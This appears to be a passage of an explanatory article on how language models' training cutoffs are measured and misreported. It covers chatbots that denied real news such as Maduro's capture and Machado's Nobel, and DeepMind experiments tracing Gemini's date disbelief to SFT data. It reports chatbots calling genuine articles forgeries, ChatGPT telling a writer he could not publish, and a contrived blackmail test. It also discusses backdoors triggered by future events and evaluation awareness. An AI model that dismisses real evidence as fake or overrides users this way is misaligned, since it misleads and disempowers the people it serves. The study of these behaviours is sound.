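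Perplexity also requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold, so newer methods ask the model questions instead. Pęzik and colleagues selected 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 that nobody could have answered reliably beforehand, such as the date of an actor's death. They had another model score each answer from 0 to 2, then used a statistical method to find dates after which the scores fell sharply. Many models had two such dates. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 on events from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. The researchers suggest that the first drop may mark the end of the main pretraining data and the second the end of a later, thinner addition.

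Qian and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about financial facts, leaving out figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. They took a model's knowledge to end in the last quarter in which its accuracy stayed above a threshold. The threshold is halfway between the accuracy expected from guessing, about 27%, and the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020. If a model scored 77% on those years, its threshold would be 27% + ½ × (77% − 27%) = 52%.

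In a third approach, Jia asked models up to 20 times about each month's market outcome and estimated each model's cutoff as the last month it claimed to recall in more than a tenth of its answers. For the twelve models that did better than guessing, the estimates ran from December 2023 to October 2025. Among the seven with official cutoffs, the estimate was three to eight months earlier than the official date for five, the same for one, and a month later for one. *Re-Search* (2026), a study of how language models come up with research ideas, uses Jia's estimate for a Qwen model whose developer gives no date.

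These methods can give very different results for the same model. Meta gives December 2023 as the cutoff for Llama 3.3 70B. Pęzik and colleagues found the last sharp drop in September 2023, but Qian and colleagues put the end of the model's financial knowledge in the second quarter of 2021. Both results can be right, because thousands of pages may mention who won an election, while few repeat the average oil price for a particular month.

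Researchers who train a model only on old text know its true cutoff, so they can check how its knowledge changes near that date. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) measured how well a model of classical Chinese with a cutoff of 1840 predicted histories that narrate events year by year. The model's predictions got worse gradually, starting before 1840. The court chronicles in its training data stop in 1820, because officials didn't compile those of the next reign until 1856. The same kind of delay leaves a modern model with little text about the last few months before its cutoff. Some models with no 1840 cutoff also did worse on the later years, though by less, so part of the decline came from the histories themselves.

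*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested TypewriterLM and similar models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Prediction errors began to rise shortly before each model's cutoff and were higher after it. Because this rise couldn't rule out that some later text had slipped into the training data, the paper also used direct questions to test whether the models could recall each event. A model's failure to recall later events shows that its data is clean only if it can recall earlier ones, because a model that recalls nothing would fail on later events whatever its data contained.

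### Why models misreport their cutoffs

The simplest way to find a cutoff is to ask the model, but the answers are often wrong. The table compares some of these answers with developers' dates and with measurements. The answers and measurements come from the same two studies.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's answer | Last drop found by Pęzik and colleagues | End of knowledge found by Qian and colleagues |
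|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | October 2024 | not tested | third quarter of 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | first quarter of 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | September 2023 | second quarter of 2021 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | none published | July 2024 | not tested | third quarter of 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | December 2024 | not tested |
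| Grok 4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | January 2025 | not tested |
| gpt-oss-120b | mid-2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | not tested |

When models misstate their cutoff, they usually give a date that is too early. Of the 34 models for which Pęzik and colleagues found at least one drop, 20 gave a cutoff clearly earlier than the last drop. If a model estimates the current date by adding a typical lag to a cutoff that is too early, its estimate will be too early by the same amount. If gpt-oss-120b started from September 2021 and added eighteen months, it would arrive at March 2023, more than two years before OpenAI released it in August 2025.

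A model can't learn its own cutoff from pretraining the way it learns historical dates, because developers usually announce the cutoff at release, after the data has ended. But the web is full of statements about the cutoffs of older models. September 2021 was the official cutoff of GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. Besides gpt-oss-120b, the smaller gpt-oss-20b and an unrelated open model, OpenChat 3.5, also gave that date. They probably learned it from text about older chatbots or from examples those chatbots wrote. Pęzik and colleagues suggest two other explanations for gpt-oss-120b, either that OpenAI trained it to be very cautious about what it claims to know or that it is bad at assessing its own knowledge.

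Developers can also teach a model the official date during SFT or put it in the system prompt, where it may be wrong. This may be why Llama 3.3 gives exactly the date that Meta publishes. The answer is then correct about the training data but doesn't show what the model remembers. Qian and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 claimed to know financial facts from as late as early 2023, seven quarters past the point where its accuracy had fallen to about the level of guessing.

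A model trained to respect an official cutoff date can deny knowledge of later events even when its training data included them. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that GPT-4o denied knowledge of any event from November 2023 onward, in line with its official October cutoff, although its real knowledge may extend a few months further.

GPT-5 gave a cutoff only a month off, but it was much worse at judging which individual facts it knew. It answered 76% of the financial questions correctly but claimed to know only 38% of the answers. For instance, it denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021, then picked the correct $55.51 from four options. Two small Qwen models overestimated their knowledge, claiming to know about 70% of the facts but getting only 36% or 37% right, not far above the 27% expected from guessing.

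This weakens the argument from ignorance even for events before the cutoff. A model that doubts a report because it doesn't remember the event is relying on its own judgment of what it remembers, and that judgment can be wrong. GPT-5 denied knowing 46% of the facts from the period its knowledge covered, but answered three-quarters of those correctly. Exact figures are a hard case, and the model would probably judge its memory of a famous event better.

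### Can models tell past events from future ones?

A document doesn't always give its date, so it would help if a model could recognise material from after its cutoff by its content. Safety researchers took an interest in this ability because of backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when it encounters a particular trigger. If the trigger were news from after the training cutoff, the model could behave well in every test that used older material and behave differently once people were using it.

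In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price and colleagues trained a simple classifier on models' activations that separated headlines about past events from headlines about future ones with about 90% accuracy. They also built models with backdoors triggered by headlines about future events, and found that ordinary safety training removed these backdoors effectively at the modest model sizes they tested. In the same year, Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset, a large set of questions about what models know of themselves and their circumstances, including some on the training cutoff and the current date. Both studies used models that are now several generations old.

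The 90% result shows that the activations contained a usable signal, but not that the models would have identified the later events as being in the future. A headline from after the cutoff contains new names and unexpected combinations of familiar ones, so a classifier could succeed by detecting unfamiliar text. An obscure event from 1995 may be just as unfamiliar, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't show that an event happened after the cutoff.

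Van Adrichem and colleagues tested prompts that named events instead of years, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there". Those Games took place in 2026, more than two years after OLMo 2's data ended, but the model still favored the past tense. It did so for all the events, from 2010 to 2028, and even more strongly after SFT. The wording may partly explain this, since sentences that begin with "During the" and an event usually describe the past. Even so, the model's ability to match tense to date depended on seeing a year and did not carry over to events whose dates it would have had to recall.

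They also asked the models for the most recent example of something that recurs, such as the host city of the latest Summer Olympics. Base models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff only 4% of the time and an older one 81% of the time. After SFT, the models declined to answer 54% of the time and gave the current answer in 25% of cases. If a model took the latest event it could recall as the present, it would often place the present years before its own cutoff.

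Larger models respond differently to questions about events after their cutoff. When Pęzik and colleagues asked about events after the last drop in each model's scores, Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions and GPT-4o declined 99%. gpt-oss-120b declined only 32% and the small Gemma 3 4B only 13%, and these models often made up an answer. But many of the questions included a date, such as "early on December 4, 2024". A model could decline those by comparing the date with the cutoff it had learned, without recognising anything about the event.

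A model's "I don't know" is also a poor sign that an event happened after its knowledge ended. In tests by Qian and colleagues, GPT-5 correctly denied knowing any of the 231 facts from after that point, but it also denied knowing roughly 510 of the 1,109 earlier ones. Only 31% of its denials were therefore about later facts, though this share depends on how many old and new facts a test contains.

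Jia removed anything that would identify the period from a month's economic figures and asked models to work out when the figures came from. Claude Haiku 4.5 named the right year for about 20% of the months, and one Qwen model for 9%. Another model got 11 of 16 answers right for recent months that Jia had expected to fall after the models' cutoffs, but it turned out to remember data from 9 of the 17 months in that period. On the months it couldn't remember, it was right in 3 cases out of 8. Economic figures are harder to date than news articles, which are full of names and references to other events, but these results give little reason to expect that a model can reliably date a new document from its content alone.

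## Why have chatbots denied real events and called the evidence fake?

In several public incidents in 2025 and 2026, chatbots told users that real events had never happened, when they could have said that they had no information about them. Some had not searched the web and treated their lack of information as proof. Others had evidence in the conversation, usually because a user had pasted it in, and dismissed it as mistaken or forged. Searching would probably prevent most denials of the first kind, but it helps less if the model also rejects the search results.

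### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas and took him to New York to face drug trafficking charges. Hours later, Brian Barrett, executive editor of WIRED, asked several chatbots about it. As Marcus (2026) recounts in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, ChatGPT and Perplexity got it wrong, while Claude and Google's chatbot did not. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and attributed the confusion to sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, answered that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that contrary claims probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios.

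*AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026) reports that the version of ChatGPT Barrett used had a cutoff of September 2024. The raid took place fifteen months later, so the model's ignorance of it was not evidence that it hadn't happened. The model did have some reason for caution, since foreign armies very rarely seize a sitting president and Barrett had not given it an article to read. But people also rarely ask about the capture of a president unless they have heard that one took place. Without a search, the model should have answered that Maduro was president when its training data ended and that this might have changed.

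Perplexity's answer came closer because it included the date of its information. CJR accepts that the answer was therefore technically accurate, but points out that the rest of it dismissed the question and implied that someone had misled the user. A confident answer like this could persuade people that they have been manipulated when they have only read the news.

### Why chatbots that can search often don't

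News organisations had already reported the raid when Barrett asked, and both products could search the web. WIRED described the wrong answers as "expected behavior" for models with old training data. CJR disagrees. Its partner, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, and ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the old training data can't fully explain the earlier answer. The Tow Center says the answers differed because ChatGPT is inconsistent about when it searches.

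The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus saw an improvement even sooner. A couple of hours after reading about Barrett's test, he ran a few trials of his own, found the problem gone, and inferred that OpenAI's staff had patched it. They may have, but ChatGPT might also have begun to search because the story had spread, or because whether it searches can vary even for the same question. A few queries can't distinguish these explanations. Marcus also regards such errors as inherent in language models, whose knowledge stops at the time of their training. That explains why ChatGPT didn't know about the raid, but not why it denied that the raid had happened, and Claude and Google's chatbot avoided the error on the same day.

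Chatbots don't search every time mainly because a live search uses more computing power and makes the user wait, according to CJR. Companies therefore use automated routing systems that select which requests need a search, based on their wording and context. The companies do not disclose how these systems work, and the details probably change often. Routing fails when the system wrongly classifies a question as answerable from the model's training. It can also fail for reasons the user can't see. A Perplexity spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, told WIRED that the company's system had flagged Barrett's question as "likely fraud". CJR takes this to mean that the system used less computing power on the question and may have relied on old information.

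A model that decides for itself whether to search also has to judge whether its information is out of date, and it may have only that information to go on. A wrong idea of today's date can therefore prevent the search that would correct it. Suppose, for illustration, that a wrong answer is twenty times as bad for the user as a search, so that a search is worthwhile whenever there is more than a 5% chance that the answer has changed. If ministers last two years on average, a model that assumes one month has passed since its cutoff will estimate a 4% chance that the minister has changed, and it won't search. A model that allows for fifteen months, the true figure for ChatGPT in Barrett's test, will estimate 46% and search.

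The wording of a question may also give no sign that its answer has changed. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put news questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Copilot. RNZ (2025) reports that when journalists asked "Who is the Pope?", ChatGPT told Finland's Yle that it was Francis, and Copilot and Gemini told Dutch broadcasters the same. Francis had already died, and Leo XIV had succeeded him. The question looks like general knowledge, and its answer had been the same for twelve years. Outdated information was one of the most common problems in the study's roughly 3,000 responses.

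CJR concludes that failing to search on a straightforward question about current events is "a product defect", because companies advertise search as the way their products stay current. It also objects to WIRED's advice to remember that chatbots may be stuck in the past, since users can't see how a system has routed their question. The argument is convincing for questions like Barrett's. A routing system can sensibly skip the search when somebody asks for the boiling point of water, and it will sometimes misjudge a question like the one about the Pope. But a chatbot has an obvious reason to search before telling a user that a major event did not happen.

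### María Corina Machado's Nobel Prize

If a model hasn't searched the web, a user can paste in an article, but the model may dismiss it as false. *Who won the Nobel Peace Prize?* (Earp, 2026) describes a conversation with ChatGPT 5.2 on 6 January 2026. Brian Earp had read in the New York Times that the Venezuelan opposition leader María Corina Machado had won the Nobel Peace Prize, and he asked ChatGPT why. ChatGPT replied that she had not won it. It suggested that he was probably thinking of the Sakharov Prize, a human rights award that the European Parliament gave to her and Edmundo González Urrutia in 2024.

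Machado won the Nobel in October 2025. The model had information about her earlier prize but not the Nobel, so its effective cutoff for this subject probably fell between the two. That information was correct and didn't contradict Earp's question, because one person can win both prizes, but the model used it to explain away the Nobel.

Earp then pasted in the sentence from the newspaper. ChatGPT called the passage "factually wrong", suggested that the newspaper had mixed up the two prizes, and recommended a correction. It accepted that the New York Times had printed the sentence but rejected the claim, based only on its own memory. Newspapers make mistakes, but a model is far more likely to have missed a recent prize than a major newspaper is to invent one.

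Earp remembered the headlines about Machado's prize, but the replies were persuasive enough that he briefly wondered whether he and the newspaper were both wrong. He searched Google and sent ChatGPT a screenshot of what he found. His reaction supports CJR's worry about confident denials, since a user who had not seen those headlines might have stopped checking after the first reply.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

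The best-known case of a model rejecting evidence came two months earlier. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had early access to Gemini 3, which has a cutoff of January 2025, and tried it the day before its November launch. In Karpathy's own account, quoted in *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, the model would not accept that it was 2025 and kept inventing reasons why he must be tricking it. He thought he had probably been using an earlier version with an outdated system prompt.

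Karpathy showed the model articles, images and Wikipedia entries from 2025. It replied that he had made them with generative AI and listed the "dead giveaways". When he gave it results from Google Image Search, it pointed to tiny details in the thumbnails as signs that they were fake too. He later realised he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and accepted that he was right. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* (2025) adds that it apologised.

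Some of the model's caution was defensible. Everything it saw came from one person, who could have forged it all. If the system prompt stated an old date, the model also had a seemingly reliable reason to think the year was still 2024. But it went well beyond withholding judgment and called the pages fake. The pages were real, so the giveaways it listed could not have been signs of forgery. It had apparently decided first that the pages were impossible and then looked for details to support that conclusion. It treated each new page as another fake because it didn't take seriously a much simpler explanation, that its training data had ended some time ago.

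The search results may have been more convincing because they came from a tool, not from the person the model suspected, and because they included many pages that Karpathy had not selected. Search does not always convince a model, however. The same article mentions a user called Williawa, who found that Gemini doubted it was November 2025 in a substantial fraction of sessions in the code editor Cursor, and sometimes doubted its web search results too. Other users found that its reasoning treated the present as fictional, and a commenter on *Gemini's hypothetical present* had often seen the same thing.

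### Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above some search results, got the year wrong even though they are part of a search engine. In late May 2025, a Reddit user typed "Is it 2025?" into Google, and the overview gave the correct day and month but said the year was 2024. Android Authority's *Don't Google "Is it 2025?" unless you want to laugh* (2025) repeated the search and also got the wrong year. The news reports don't identify the model behind these answers, so its cutoff is unknown.

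Search Engine Land's *Is it Tuesday?* (2025) collected more examples on Thursday 29 May. One overview gave the correct date but called it a Wednesday, citing Google's homepage, which had no information about the day. Another said it was 28 May 2024 and cited "a calendar". In 2024, 29 May fell on a Wednesday, so a wrong year could also explain the wrong weekday in the first overview. The system may have combined the current day and month with a year from its training or from an old calendar page. The errors weren't consistent, since another overview correctly gave the next day as Friday.

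This system's error was to answer a question about the date without relying on a clock. Google had the right date available. When Android Authority typed "What year is it?", Google displayed 2025 with no overview. Nobody had tried to deceive the system, and its answer contained no accusation of forgery.

Google said it was working on an update, and by 30 May the overview gave the right year when Android Authority tried it. Google also stopped hiding the warning that AI answers may contain mistakes, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI Overview now correctly answers it's 2025* (2025). But Schwartz (2025), in *Google AI Overview thinks it's still 2024, sometimes*, still got 2024 in about a tenth of his attempts. One reply was that it was not 2025 because the current year was 2025. The correct replies included the phrase "the provided information", although he had provided none, and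 he suspected a manual fix. The phrase would also make sense if Google had started putting the date in the model's prompt, but in that case the model did not always use it.

### Did the behaviour continue in 2026?

ChatGPT was still rejecting good evidence of Maduro's capture more than three months after the raid. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a long conversation from April 2026, though it doesn't identify the version of ChatGPT or whether search was on. ChatGPT told the blogger that Maduro was still in power and asked for an actual article. The blogger pasted in a BBC report, then one from the Associated Press, then the full transcript of President Trump's State of the Union address, which described the raid. ChatGPT dismissed each as probably fabricated.

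ChatGPT objected to missing spaces in the BBC byline and a stray "ADVERTISEMENT" in the text, both of which are common when somebody copies an article from a web page. The AP report looked more authentic, and ChatGPT called that revealing too. It complained that the articles lacked wider confirmation, then that the speech agreed with them too neatly. This reasoning violates Bayes' theorem, because if sloppy formatting makes a forgery more likely, clean formatting must make it less likely. ChatGPT counted both as signs of forgery, so its conclusion didn't depend on the evidence.

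ChatGPT also argued that such an event would leave "a massive, undeniable trail" in the world's news. But it showed no sign of having searched for that news, and it dismissed each piece of evidence that the blogger supplied. The argument would have been good if ChatGPT had searched and found nothing.

ChatGPT changed its answer only after the blogger raised a new story, about a soldier who had won around $400,000 by betting on the raid. At first it accepted that the betting scandal was probably real but still doubted the raid. When the blogger told it to look into the capture, it reviewed "the material in this conversation", most of which it had already rejected, and concluded that Maduro did appear to be in American custody. It continued to deny that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York until 22 May, when the blogger asked again.

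In *ChatGPT Tried To Gaslight Me and Flamed Out* (2026), the writer Abe Gurko describes a similar argument he had with ChatGPT about Mamdani on 22 April. Mamdani had taken office on 1 January, but ChatGPT named his predecessor, Eric Adams, as the current mayor. It eventually conceded, but when Gurko later showed it a draft of his article about the argument, it again denied that Mamdani was mayor and told him he could not publish the piece. A reader who asked the same question also got Adams as the answer, but ChatGPT corrected itself when told to search for the latest information.

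These cases show that the behaviour continued into the spring of 2026, but not how common it was or whether it has declined since. People are more likely to publish a bizarre argument with a chatbot than an ordinary correction, and Gurko wrote that ChatGPT had always corrected its mistakes in the two years he had used it before. His case also involved an older model, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5 the day after the argument. In September 2026, *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* in Tom's Guide still warned that the latest models were not always the most accurate, although an outdated answer is a milder fault than a denial.

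Asking newer models the same questions would not show whether they handle unfamiliar news any better. GPT-6 Astra, for example, has a cutoff of 30 April 2026, so it could have learned about Maduro and Mamdani in training. A fair comparison would give each model real news from the same number of months after its own cutoff, once with search and once with only pasted articles. Public complaints may become rarer even if the models' reasoning stays the same, because developers now release many models sooner after their cutoffs, which leaves less news for the models to deny.

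## Where in training does disbelief about the date come from?

Only some language models decide that an article newer than their training cutoff must be fake. In 2026, Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability team published two informal posts that help explain why Gemini often doubts the date. *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compares Gemini models partway through training with the finished products. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, published on 14 June, looks for the training examples responsible for this doubt.

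### How the team measured date disbelief

The test gives Gemini 800 prompts to summarise documents dated 2026. A second model checks whether Gemini's reasoning or answer expresses doubt that it is 2026, and the score is the percentage of runs in which it finds such doubt. Most experiments used Gemini 3 Flash, whose cutoff is January 2025, so the documents were dated at least eleven months after its training data ended.

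The score measures how often doubt about a document appears, whether or not it affects the answer. If Gemini wondered in its reasoning whether a report was fictional and then summarised it correctly, the run would count as much as one in which it told the user that the report was a hoax. A low score doesn't prove good judgment, because a model that never paid attention to dates would score zero.

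### Is supervised fine-tuning enough to cause it?

After SFT, developers usually continue with reinforcement learning (RL), in which they score the model's own attempts at a task and adjust its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. To see how much the stages after SFT matter, the team compared the production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions it had made by applying only SFT, on Google's own mixture of examples, to the pretrained models.

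The tests covered unsafe answers to harmful requests, refusals of harmless ones, cheating on a programming task, and decisions in short ethical dilemmas. A grader also checked the responses to the dilemmas for evaluation awareness. The team also graded responses to 50,000 anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio. The SFT-only and production models got very similar results. The team concluded that pretraining and SFT together seem to cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant behaviour.

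The descriptions of these tests don't mention date disbelief, so the comparison doesn't show that the production models doubt the date as often as the SFT-only ones. The second post does report date disbelief in Gemini 3 Flash after SFT alone, so RL isn't necessary for the behaviour in that model, though it could still make it more or less common.

One reader of the first post suggested that Google's RL might be bad at changing safety behaviour. If so, the similarity would reflect Google's methods, and another company's RL might have a much larger effect. The team also warns against applying the result to other model families and says it may not hold for future versions of Gemini.

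### Training Gemini on other models' answers

Another model, called the teacher, often writes the example answers for SFT. Gemini's disbelief could come from pretraining, the prompts in Google's SFT data, or the answers. To separate these possible causes, the team used prompts from Olmo 3, the successor to Ai2's OLMo 2, which showed no date disbelief after its own SFT.

The team picked 10,000 of Olmo's SFT prompts at random and used four sets of answers to them. One set was Olmo's original answers, which Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1 had written. For the other three, the team had Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, answer each prompt once. It then trained the pretraining-only version of Gemini 3 Flash separately on each set. The table shows these four runs below the two ordinary models.

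| Pretrained model | Prompts | Who wrote the answers | Date disbelief after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Google's | Google's usual SFT data | yes |
| Olmo 3 | Olmo's | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 | no |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Olmo's | Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Olmo's | QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 | no |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Olmo's | Kimi K2.5 | no |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Olmo's | GLM 5.1 | no |

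The last four runs used the same pretrained model and the same prompts, so the difference must come from the answers. The disbelief also appeared with Olmo's prompts, so it doesn't depend on Google's own. Pretraining alone can't cause it, because the same pretrained model lost the disbelief when trained on other teachers' answers.

This is further evidence against Marcus's view that such errors are inherent in language models. Gemini 3 Flash had the same cutoff in all four runs and had learned nothing about 2026 in pretraining. The Olmo answers can't have contained news about 2026 either, because the two models that wrote them were released in early 2025. Yet after training on those answers, Gemini 3 Flash no longer doubted the date.

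The student may have learned instead to allow for the time since its cutoff, or it may just have stopped thinking about the date. The team addressed a similar question when it tested for blackmail, using a contrived scenario that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail someone. It also checked whether the model recognised the opportunity. Olmo hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it also hardly ever recognised that it could, so its good score probably reflected a lack of ability. A similar check for dates would count how often each model noticed that a document was newer than its training data, and how often it then doubted the document.

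The students' scores on date disbelief and blackmail broadly followed their teachers', although each teacher scored higher on date disbelief than the student trained on its answers, and the students scored higher on blackmail. The teacher had little effect on a third behaviour, the amount of negative emotion the models expressed when the team repeatedly told them they were wrong. That amount fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Google's.

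The team calls all three behaviours "hereditary". The word fits date disbelief because, if one Gemini model writes training answers for the next, the next can inherit the doubt even if nobody intended to teach it. RL may still have a role, since the team points out that a behaviour RL produces in a teacher could pass to later models through SFT. The experiments trace the disbelief back one generation, to Gemini 3.1 Pro, but don't show how that model acquired it.

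### Replacing answers and deleting prompts

The team next tried to find out which of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers caused the date disbelief. As a baseline, they mixed the two sets at random, using either the Gemini or the Olmo answer for each prompt. Disbelief increased smoothly with the share of Gemini answers. If the increase were exactly proportional, changing the source of a random 7% of answers would change disbelief by about 7% of the gap between the two original runs.

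A grader then picked out the 734 prompts, about 7% of the total, for which the Gemini answer or the Olmo answer mentioned a date. The team trained Gemini 3 Flash on four versions of the data:

| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other 9,266 prompts | Date disbelief |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Olmo | yes |
| Olmo | Gemini | no |
| prompts deleted | Gemini | yes, almost unchanged |
| prompts deleted | Olmo | no |

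Gemini's answers to the 734 date prompts were enough to produce disbelief about the date, even when more than nine-tenths of the answers came from Olmo's data. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with Olmo's removed the disbelief, even when Gemini had written all the other answers. But deleting these prompts altogether had almost no effect.

An invented example shows why replacing an answer can have such a different effect from deleting the prompt. Suppose a prompt asks for a training plan for a marathon in October 2025. One teacher reasons that the race must be hypothetical, while another just counts back the weeks from October. A student trained on the second answer gets an example of treating a recent date as ordinary. If the developer deletes the prompt, the student is trained on neither answer, and how it treats dates depends on the rest of its training data. When the rest comes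 from Gemini, the student apparently ends up with Gemini's doubts.

The student still doubted the date when it had seen none of Gemini's answers to the date prompts. The team describes these prompts as both sufficient and necessary for the behaviour, but this result shows that "necessary" is too strong. The disbelief seems to require that no other examples teach the student to treat dates differently.

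The experiment also shows the advantage of replacing data over the more usual method of removing it. If many overlapping parts of the data can each cause a behaviour, removing one will have no visible effect, and a researcher may wrongly conclude that it didn't matter. The team compares its method to activation patching, which van Adrichem and colleagues used to copy activations between runs of OLMo 2. They, too, found that the SFT examples largely determined what year the model gave when asked.

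The team tried four other groups of prompts: those where either answer involved roleplay (540), those where either was a refusal (210), a subset of 89 refusals from one safety dataset, and those where either answer mentioned that the model might be in a simulation (a surprisingly large 2,327). None affected date disbelief more than the team expected from the amount of data involved. The simulation group was three times the size of the date group, so its small effect suggests that Gemini's doubts about the date are not just a symptom of a general suspicion that its surroundings are unreal.

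Blackmail was much less localised than disbelief, as almost every group affected it. Putting Gemini's answers into the 89 refusals, less than 1% of the data, was enough to increase it. The roleplay prompts affected blackmail in the same way that the date prompts affected disbelief, and deleting them also failed.

Deleting examples also had limited effects in some other experiments. In Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, the same team found that its artificial training conversations too often began by validating the user's emotions. After it removed those conversations and retrained the model, the share of responses that opened this way fell only from 26% to 20%. The ordinary SFT data in the mixture may have caused some of the remaining ones.

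*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) used teacher models with implanted quirks, such as a peppy tone that escalates over a conversation. Removing all answers flagged as showing a quirk did not significantly change how often the student models later confessed to it. Confessing to a quirk isn't the same as having it, so this is only a loose parallel to Gemini's behaviour.

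### What could the remaining answers be teaching?

After the deletion, the student learned to doubt the date from 9,266 Gemini answers in which the grader had found no mention of a date. This may be because some of those answers contain milder versions of the same behaviour, such as calling a recent product hypothetical or saying that Gemini can't confirm a company exists. A grader looking for dates would miss such remarks, but a student could generalise from them to doubting a document from 2026. This would also explain why disbelief rises smoothly with the share of Gemini answers. The team considers it a possible cause but has not found any such examples.

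Another explanation is that the student infers what sort of character would give all these answers. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a model learns to imitate many characters during pretraining, and that later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. In one example, after researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it stated that the United States had 38 states, which was true in the 1880s. The training included nothing about the number of states, but a person who uses those bird names is more likely to be living in the nineteenth century.

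Gemini's answers could similarly suggest an assistant that lives in 2024, or one quick to suspect a trick. Deleting the answers about dates would leave many other clues to that character, while adding 734 ordinary answers about dates would contradict the part of it that causes disbelief about the date. The team regards the smooth increase with more Gemini data as mild evidence for this kind of explanation. But the explanation based on mild examples predicts much the same results, and the team says it can't tell which one explains why deletion failed.

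A more specific version of the character explanation looks weaker. In this version, the model learns what Gemini is like from web pages during pretraining, and SFT only has to teach it that it is Gemini. But disbelief, blackmail and negative emotion responded differently to changes in the prompts and the teacher, so the team doubts that a single "Gemini-ness" controls them all. Gemini 3 Flash's training data also ended ten months before Karpathy's argument with Gemini 3 about the year, so it can't have learned to doubt the date by reading about that incident.

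One possible explanation is subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from seemingly unrelated data. In the best-known example, from a 2025 paper by Cloud and colleagues, a teacher with a preference for owls generates sequences of numbers, and a student trained only on those numbers acquires the same preference. The DeepMind team argues against this explanation because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash began pretraining with different random parameters, and the team thinks subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to start with the same ones.

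Later work has made that argument less convincing. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found subliminal transfer between small open models from the Pythia family that had started with different parameters. Transfer even worked in both directions between models with 160 million and 410 million parameters, which can't share a starting point because they have different numbers of layers. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that the effect depends on LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, and disappears when all the model's parameters are trained. If the DeepMind team trained all of Gemini 3 Flash's parameters, that finding would be a better reason to doubt subliminal learning than the different starting parameters.

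The date prompts are another reason to doubt that Gemini's answers carried a hidden signal spread evenly through all of them. With such a signal, any 734 answers should have had about the same effect. The answers that mentioned dates had a far larger effect than expected from the random mixtures, so their content mattered. A hidden signal might still account for some of the disbelief that remained after the deletion.

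### Does this apply to models other than Gemini?

All the runs that mixed teachers and prompts started from Gemini 3 Flash. None of these experiments trained Olmo on Gemini's answers, so Gemini's pretraining may make this behaviour unusually easy to teach. The ChatGPT cases of 2026 looked similar, but OpenAI's training data may have produced them in some other way.

The team calls the results in its second post preliminary and presents them mostly as charts, with no percentages for date disbelief in the text. The direction of each effect is clear, but "almost no effect" could include a small reduction that would matter in a product with many users. The experiments also use graders to select the date prompts and score the results. In its first post, the team warned that many of the behaviours its graders flagged in user prompts were probably false positives.

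A commenter on Google DeepMind's second post asked the team to publish some or all of the 800 prompts so that others could run the test. The commenter had already run a quick version on three open models, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. The Gemma models doubted the date, but not much more than Qwen did. The commenter gave no rates or prompts, so this is weak evidence about how common the behaviour is. But it suggests that date disbelief is not unique to Google's models, although the team had selected it as something that SFT-only Gemini does and other models don't.

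## Does a model that doubts the date think it is being tested?

A model that decides an article dated 2026 can't be real may conclude that a developer invented it as a test, so doubt about the date can lead to evaluation awareness. But the model may instead conclude that the user is writing a novel, wants a forecast or is playing a trick. Researchers have measured evaluation awareness far more often than date disbelief, and have almost never measured both in the same experiment.

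### How a date can look like a sign of a test

Developers often test models on invented companies, emails and news. Test writers may also choose a date after the model's cutoff so that the model can't answer from memory. A model therefore has some reason to associate unfamiliar dates with tests. As with fabricated pages, though, whether a date should raise suspicion depends on how often the model expects to see such dates in ordinary use.

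Suppose, for illustration, that a model starts with a 10% suspicion that a conversation is a test and expects half of all tests to contain a post-cutoff date. If it takes its cutoff for today, it might expect such a date in only one real conversation in a thousand. Seeing one then raises its suspicion to near certainty:

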